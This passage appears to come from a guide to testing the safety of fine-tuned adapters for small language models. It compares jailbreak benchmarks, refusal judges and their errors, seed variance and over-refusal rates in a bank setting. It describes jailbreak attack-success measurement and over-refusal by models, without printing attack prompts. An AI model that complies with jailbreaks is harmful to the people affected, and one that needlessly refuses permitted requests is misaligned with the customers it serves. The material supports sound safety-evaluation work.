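| WildJailbreak | 262,000 training pairs, harmful and benign, plus test prompts | Attack success on harmful prompts, over-refusal on benign ones |
| StrongReject | Harmful requests, with a judge that scores each response from 0 to 1 | How much harmful help the responses give |
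| XSTest | 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 contrasting unsafe prompts | Share of each group refused |
| OR-Bench | A large set of generated prompts that look harmful but are not | Over-refusal |

HarmBench has 400 text-only requests. Paramkusham used the 200 short "standard" ones. Another 100 ask for copyrighted text, and the last 100 each come with a passage that the request refers to. Mazeika and colleagues found that attacks succeeded considerably more often on requests with a passage. The bank's customers paste in fund descriptions, so its tests should include long prompts as well as single questions.

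HarmBench counts an attempt as a success even if the model's output doesn't work, as with faulty code. This rule suits small models, whose mistakes could otherwise pass for refusals. The benchmark also sets aside 100 requests for development, and its creators ask developers not to tune on the other 410.

To build the WildJailbreak dataset, *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) found about 5,700 distinct jailbreak tactics in logs of real conversations and had language models combine them into new prompts. The dataset's disguised benign prompts are useful in step 3 because they show whether an adapter has learned to refuse any disguised prompt, even when the request itself is harmless.

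A StrongReject score is an average of graded marks, so a score of 0.11 could come from a few fully harmful answers or many slightly harmful ones. It doesn't mean that 11% of attacks succeeded. To calculate a success rate, researchers have to choose a threshold for counting an attack as successful, often 0.5.

These benchmarks cover general harms, and the bank still has to write its own prompts for steps 1 to 3.

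### How judges err

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three ways to detect refusals: searching for stock phrases, running a trained classifier, or asking a large general-purpose model. Guard models such as Llama Guard are classifiers too, but many label harm instead of refusal.

Several papers have compared such judges with people. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) used 200 responses from 32 models, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used responses to XSTest. Both measured agreement on whether each response was a refusal, while Mazeika and colleagues and *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) measured agreement on whether each response was harmful. The table gives the percentage of responses on which each judge agreed with people.

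| Source | Question | Phrase matching | Classifier | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | Refusal? | 77.5 | 90.0 (SORRY-Bench) | 94.0 (GPT-4o) |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | Refusal? | 90.0 | 96.3 (WildGuard) | – |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Harmful? | 69.9 | 66.9 (Llama Guard), 93.2 (HarmBench) | 88.4 (GPT-4) |
| *Beyond Attack Success Rate* | Harmful? | – | 77.3 (Llama Guard) | 78.0 (GPT-4o) |

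The last row is low partly because the researchers deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges disagreed. It also excludes the 108 of 240 responses that people had labelled ambiguous or partly harmful.

**Phrase matching** misses refusals that use unexpected wording. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, it missed 41 of 94 refusals, most of them indirect. But in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which studied requests from people defending computer systems, a phrase rule counted more refusals than human reviewers did, and agreed with them on 80% of responses. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of generated tokens could change the attack success rate (ASR) measured by phrase matching by up to 30%.

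A guard model that labels harm can't measure over-refusal, because a needless refusal contains nothing harmful. When *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared Llama Guard 3 with phrase matching on fine-tuned Gemma models, Llama Guard 3 usually detected less over-refusal. A classifier trained to recognize refusals, such as WildGuard, is a better choice for testing harmless requests that resemble disallowed ones. Neither kind of classifier is trained on the bank's rule about investment advice.

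**A large model** can apply that rule, but it may judge the topic instead of the answer. *SARSteer* (2025) tested models that take audio, and its large-model judge labelled 43 of 314 safe responses unsafe but only 3 of 186 unsafe responses safe. The reported attack success rate was therefore too high. A commercial judge can also change without notice, so the developer should record its version and keep the responses.

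All these judges do worse on hard cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected responses to direct requests and four automated attacks from four models, including Gemma 3 1B. People labelled 6,642 responses that StrongReject's judge had scored above 0.5. By the paper's counts, they found only 1,437 harmful, although the percentages printed beside the counts are reversed. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than guessing. Even when the judges agreed, they were sometimes all wrong, so a majority vote would not correct every error.

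The researchers left out plain refusals, which are easy to label and make up most of an ordinary test, so this result doesn't mean that judges guess on every test. But the few responses that a judge flags determine a good module's ASR, so the developer should read them all.

Suppose a judge flags 20 of 200 responses as unsafe, for an apparent ASR of 10%. The developer reads the 20 and finds that 12 are unsafe, which lowers the estimate to 6%. The developer then reads 60 of the 180 unflagged responses and finds one unsafe response. That suggests about three unsafe responses among all 180, so the corrected ASR is (12 + 3)/200, or 7.5%.

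### The apostrophe that hid refusals

In the first version of Paramkusham's preprint, Llama 3.2 1B appeared to lose most of its refusals after training on legal data. The apparent loss came from the phrase rule, which looked for refusals such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe. The model often wrote a curly one, which computers store as a different character, so the rule counted those refusals as successful attacks.

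The second version treats both apostrophes as the same character. These are the attack success rates for the same saved responses under each rule:

| Model | Original rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, before task training | 0.130 | 0.085 |
| After clean legal training, first seed | 0.840 | 0.105 |
| Second seed | 0.490 | 0.120 |
| Third seed | 0.775 | 0.080 |
| Average of the three seeds | 0.702 | 0.102 |
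| Llama 3.2 1B with the safety adapter alone | 0.985 | 0.105 |
| Gemma 2 2B with the safety adapter alone | 0.995 | 0.245 |

The error also made training runs look more different than they were. The three legal adapters refused at nearly the same rate and differed mainly in punctuation, but their scores ranged from 0.490 to 0.840. The error also distorted comparisons between models, because correcting it hardly changed the results for Gemma's task adapters.

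Paramkusham could fix the scores without rerunning the models because the responses were still on file. Reading ten of the supposed successes would have exposed the problem earlier.

### When refusal and harmlessness disagree

A response can help with an unsafe request without being harmful, for instance by explaining why its premise is wrong. It can also be neither a refusal nor an answer. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) studied how much these differences affect the results.

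The researchers fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets. They used four LoRA settings and saved a version after each of five passes through the data, which produced 400 versions. To test safety, they gave the models 1,840 unsafe prompts from four sources. They used Llama Guard 3 8B to classify whether each response was harmful, and SORRY-Bench's 7-billion-parameter judge to classify whether it fulfilled the request. They also measured task accuracy, and used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the responses as a sign of incoherence.

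For models trained on Alpaca's general instructions, the share of fulfilled requests was generally higher than the share of harmful responses. The two measures agreed more closely in larger models. On Llama 3.2 1B, the share of harmful responses often fell between the first and last training passes while the share of fulfilled requests rose, so whether further training seemed to make the model safer depended on which judge a developer used. The researchers suspect that small models' less coherent responses cause the judges to make errors, but four models from two families are too few to establish an effect of size.

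Training on short answers caused a more serious problem. This table shows the percentage of responses that Llama Guard labelled harmful, for each model's LoRA version that had the best task accuracy. ARC has multiple-choice science questions, and BoolQ has true-or-false questions.

| Model | Before training | GSM8K | Science | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
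| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

After training on ARC's short answers, the Qwen models often replied to safety prompts with a single letter or word. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, which made the models seem much more dangerous than before. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) reports a more extreme case on Llama 3.2 3B. A smaller Llama Guard labelled 99.4% of the repetitive output from some broken adapters unsafe, while GPT-4o found none of 300 such responses harmful.

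Broken output can also be rated safe, as it was when Wang and colleagues tested MobiLlama. The drop from 27.0% to 5.2% after BoolQ training could therefore reflect either better refusals or one-word replies that the guard rated safe, and the table doesn't show which.

A developer should count unusable responses separately from refusals and harmful answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity with safety scores. Repetitive nonsense can have low perplexity, so someone should also read a sample of the responses. For a model that only gives short answers, Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the safety prompts in the format of the model's task.

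The choice of test prompts can also reverse a conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful responses on SORRY-Bench's prompts but more on a set drawn from BeaverTails. Safety results should be reported with task accuracy, which can fall as the model becomes safer. On the science task, the safest version of Llama 3.2 1B with Safe LoRA cut harmful responses from 10.8% to 6.0%, but accuracy fell from 55.4% to 46.3%.

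### How much 200 prompts can show

Suppose a module fails on 4 of 200 disallowed requests. The measured ASR is 2%, but a different 200 requests of the same kind would probably give a different count. The Wilson interval estimates the range of plausible rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.02 and n = 200, the interval runs from 0.8% to 5.0%.

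A perfect score also leaves some doubt. If the true ASR is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 200 requests is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, so a module with an ASR of 1.5% still has about a 5% chance of a perfect score. After n requests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the ASR is about 3/n, so a developer who wants to show that the ASR is below 0.5% needs about 600 requests without a failure.

A comparison of two versions of a module should use the same prompts for both. Suppose the old version fails on 10 of 200 prompts and the new one on 4, with 2 failures in common. Their results then differ on only 10 prompts, with the new version succeeding on 8 and the old version on 2. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the drop in failure rate from 5% to 2% could be due to chance.

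These calculations assume that the prompts are independent and that the judge grades the responses correctly. Twenty paraphrases of one request provide little more information than the original, and confidence intervals don't account for ways of disguising requests that the test left out.

Results also vary between training seeds, as Paramkusham's replay runs showed. The evaluation loss doesn't reveal these differences. Its standard deviation across seeds was below 0.001 in most of Paramkusham's configurations, while the ASR after ordinary task training varied by up to 0.08.

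To compare two training methods, a developer should therefore train at least three adapters with each and report every result. Paramkusham considers three seeds barely enough for measuring ASR. To approve a module for release, the developer has to test the exact file that will ship, because the average ASR of other adapters trained the same way is a poor predictor of its own. If the developer picks the best of several adapters, they should measure its final ASR on new prompts, since the lowest score in a group is often partly luck.

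### How often a refusal is right

As with a detector's false positives, even a low over-refusal rate can produce more wrong refusals than correct ones when few requests are disallowed. With *CLEAR*, Gemma 2 2B refused 96% of unsafe XSTest prompts and 9.6% of safe ones. If 1% of the bank's 10,000 requests are disallowed, then at those rates the model would correctly refuse 96 of those 100 and wrongly refuse about 950 of the other 9,900. Only about 9% of its refusals would be correct.

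In general, if d is the share of requests that are disallowed, s the share of those the model refuses, and f the over-refusal rate, the share of refusals that are correct is

ds / (ds + (1 − d)f)

Real traffic would almost certainly produce fewer wrong refusals than this, because XSTest's safe prompts are designed to resemble unsafe ones, whereas most of the bank's customers ask about balances and passwords. If the model refused 0.5% of permitted requests, it would make about 50 wrong refusals alongside the 96 correct ones, so about two in three refusals would be right.

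XSTest is useful for comparing modules, but measuring how often customers will get a needless refusal requires ordinary requests. In this example, the over-refusal rate has to stay below about 1% for most refusals to be correct. If a module refused none of 1,000 sampled permitted requests, that would put the rate below about 0.3%, or about 30 wrong refusals at most in 10,000 requests.

### Testing the version that ships

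Results at full precision don't show how a model behaves after quantization. Paramkusham tested the task adapters at 16 bits per weight, so the attack success rates don't cover the 4-bit version that a phone might run. Nakka and colleagues found that some quantized models were unsafe, but they didn't run the same test on those models before quantization, so their results don't show whether quantization was the cause.

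The developer can isolate the module's effect by giving the same prompts to the model with and without it and listing every response whose label changes. Two models with the same attack success rate (ASR) may fail on different requests, and the list will show whether failures have moved into a category that matters more to the deployer. The developer can run the same comparison before and after a merge or an update.

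Both versions need the same system prompt, response length and temperature as the app. Temperature sets how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing it substantially affected safety scores. Many researchers test by always choosing the most probable token, but an app that samples tokens may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A developer whose app samples should ask each disallowed question several times and count how many questions get an unsafe answer at least once.

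A phone that generates 20 tokens a second needs about 43 minutes to produce 200 responses of 256 tokens. The developer can run the full set on a desktop computer with the same quantized file, then run a smaller set on the phone to check that the app loads the right adapter and switches it on.

### Inspecting the adapter's weights

Paul tried to predict harmful behaviour from an adapter's weights, without running the model. The experiment used 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B, all with rank 8 on the query and value projections. Ten "healthy" adapters were trained on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. Eight others were trained on its harmlessness pairs and six on its helpfulness pairs, all with the preferences reversed. Most of the rest came from a method that broke the model's ability to write.

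For each adapted matrix, Paul computed the singular value decomposition of the update ΔW and measured its size, shape and direction. One measure of shape is the stable rank,

‖ΔW‖²_F / σ₁²

where the numerator is the sum of the squared singular values and σ₁ is the largest of them. It equals 1 when the whole update lies along one direction and rises as the update spreads over more. For direction, Paul compared each update's main directions with those of an average healthy adapter. A simple classifier then used these measures to estimate the probability that an adapter had drifted from the healthy group.

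The adapters also responded to 330 harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3 1B judged the responses. The attack success rate (ASR) averaged 11.2% for the healthy adapters, 26.6% for those trained on reversed harmlessness pairs and 15.3% for those trained on reversed helpfulness pairs. Across these 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's probability and the ASR was 0.72.

This correlation mostly reflects a difference between two groups. The healthy adapters had probabilities near 0.001 and the others near 0.999, so the classifier's probabilities did not separate slightly harmful adapters from very harmful ones. Its test set contained only 11 adapters, so most of the 24 had probably been in its training data.

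The healthy adapters also came from supervised training, while the other 14 came from direct preference optimization (DPO). The classifier may partly have learned to recognize DPO, in which case it could flag a good refusal adapter trained that way. It also rated every adapter made with the third, faulty method as healthier than every DPO adapter.

Within the harmful group, the size of the update had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with the ASR. But the group had only eight adapters, and both quantities rose with the number of training steps. The measurements also covered one base model and only two kinds of matrix, so they would miss changes to the MLP blocks.

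For now, a developer can use weight measurements to spot an unusual file among adapters made with the same recipe. An adapter whose update is three times as large as its predecessor's deserves a closer look, but one with normal measurements still has to go through all five steps of the test plan.
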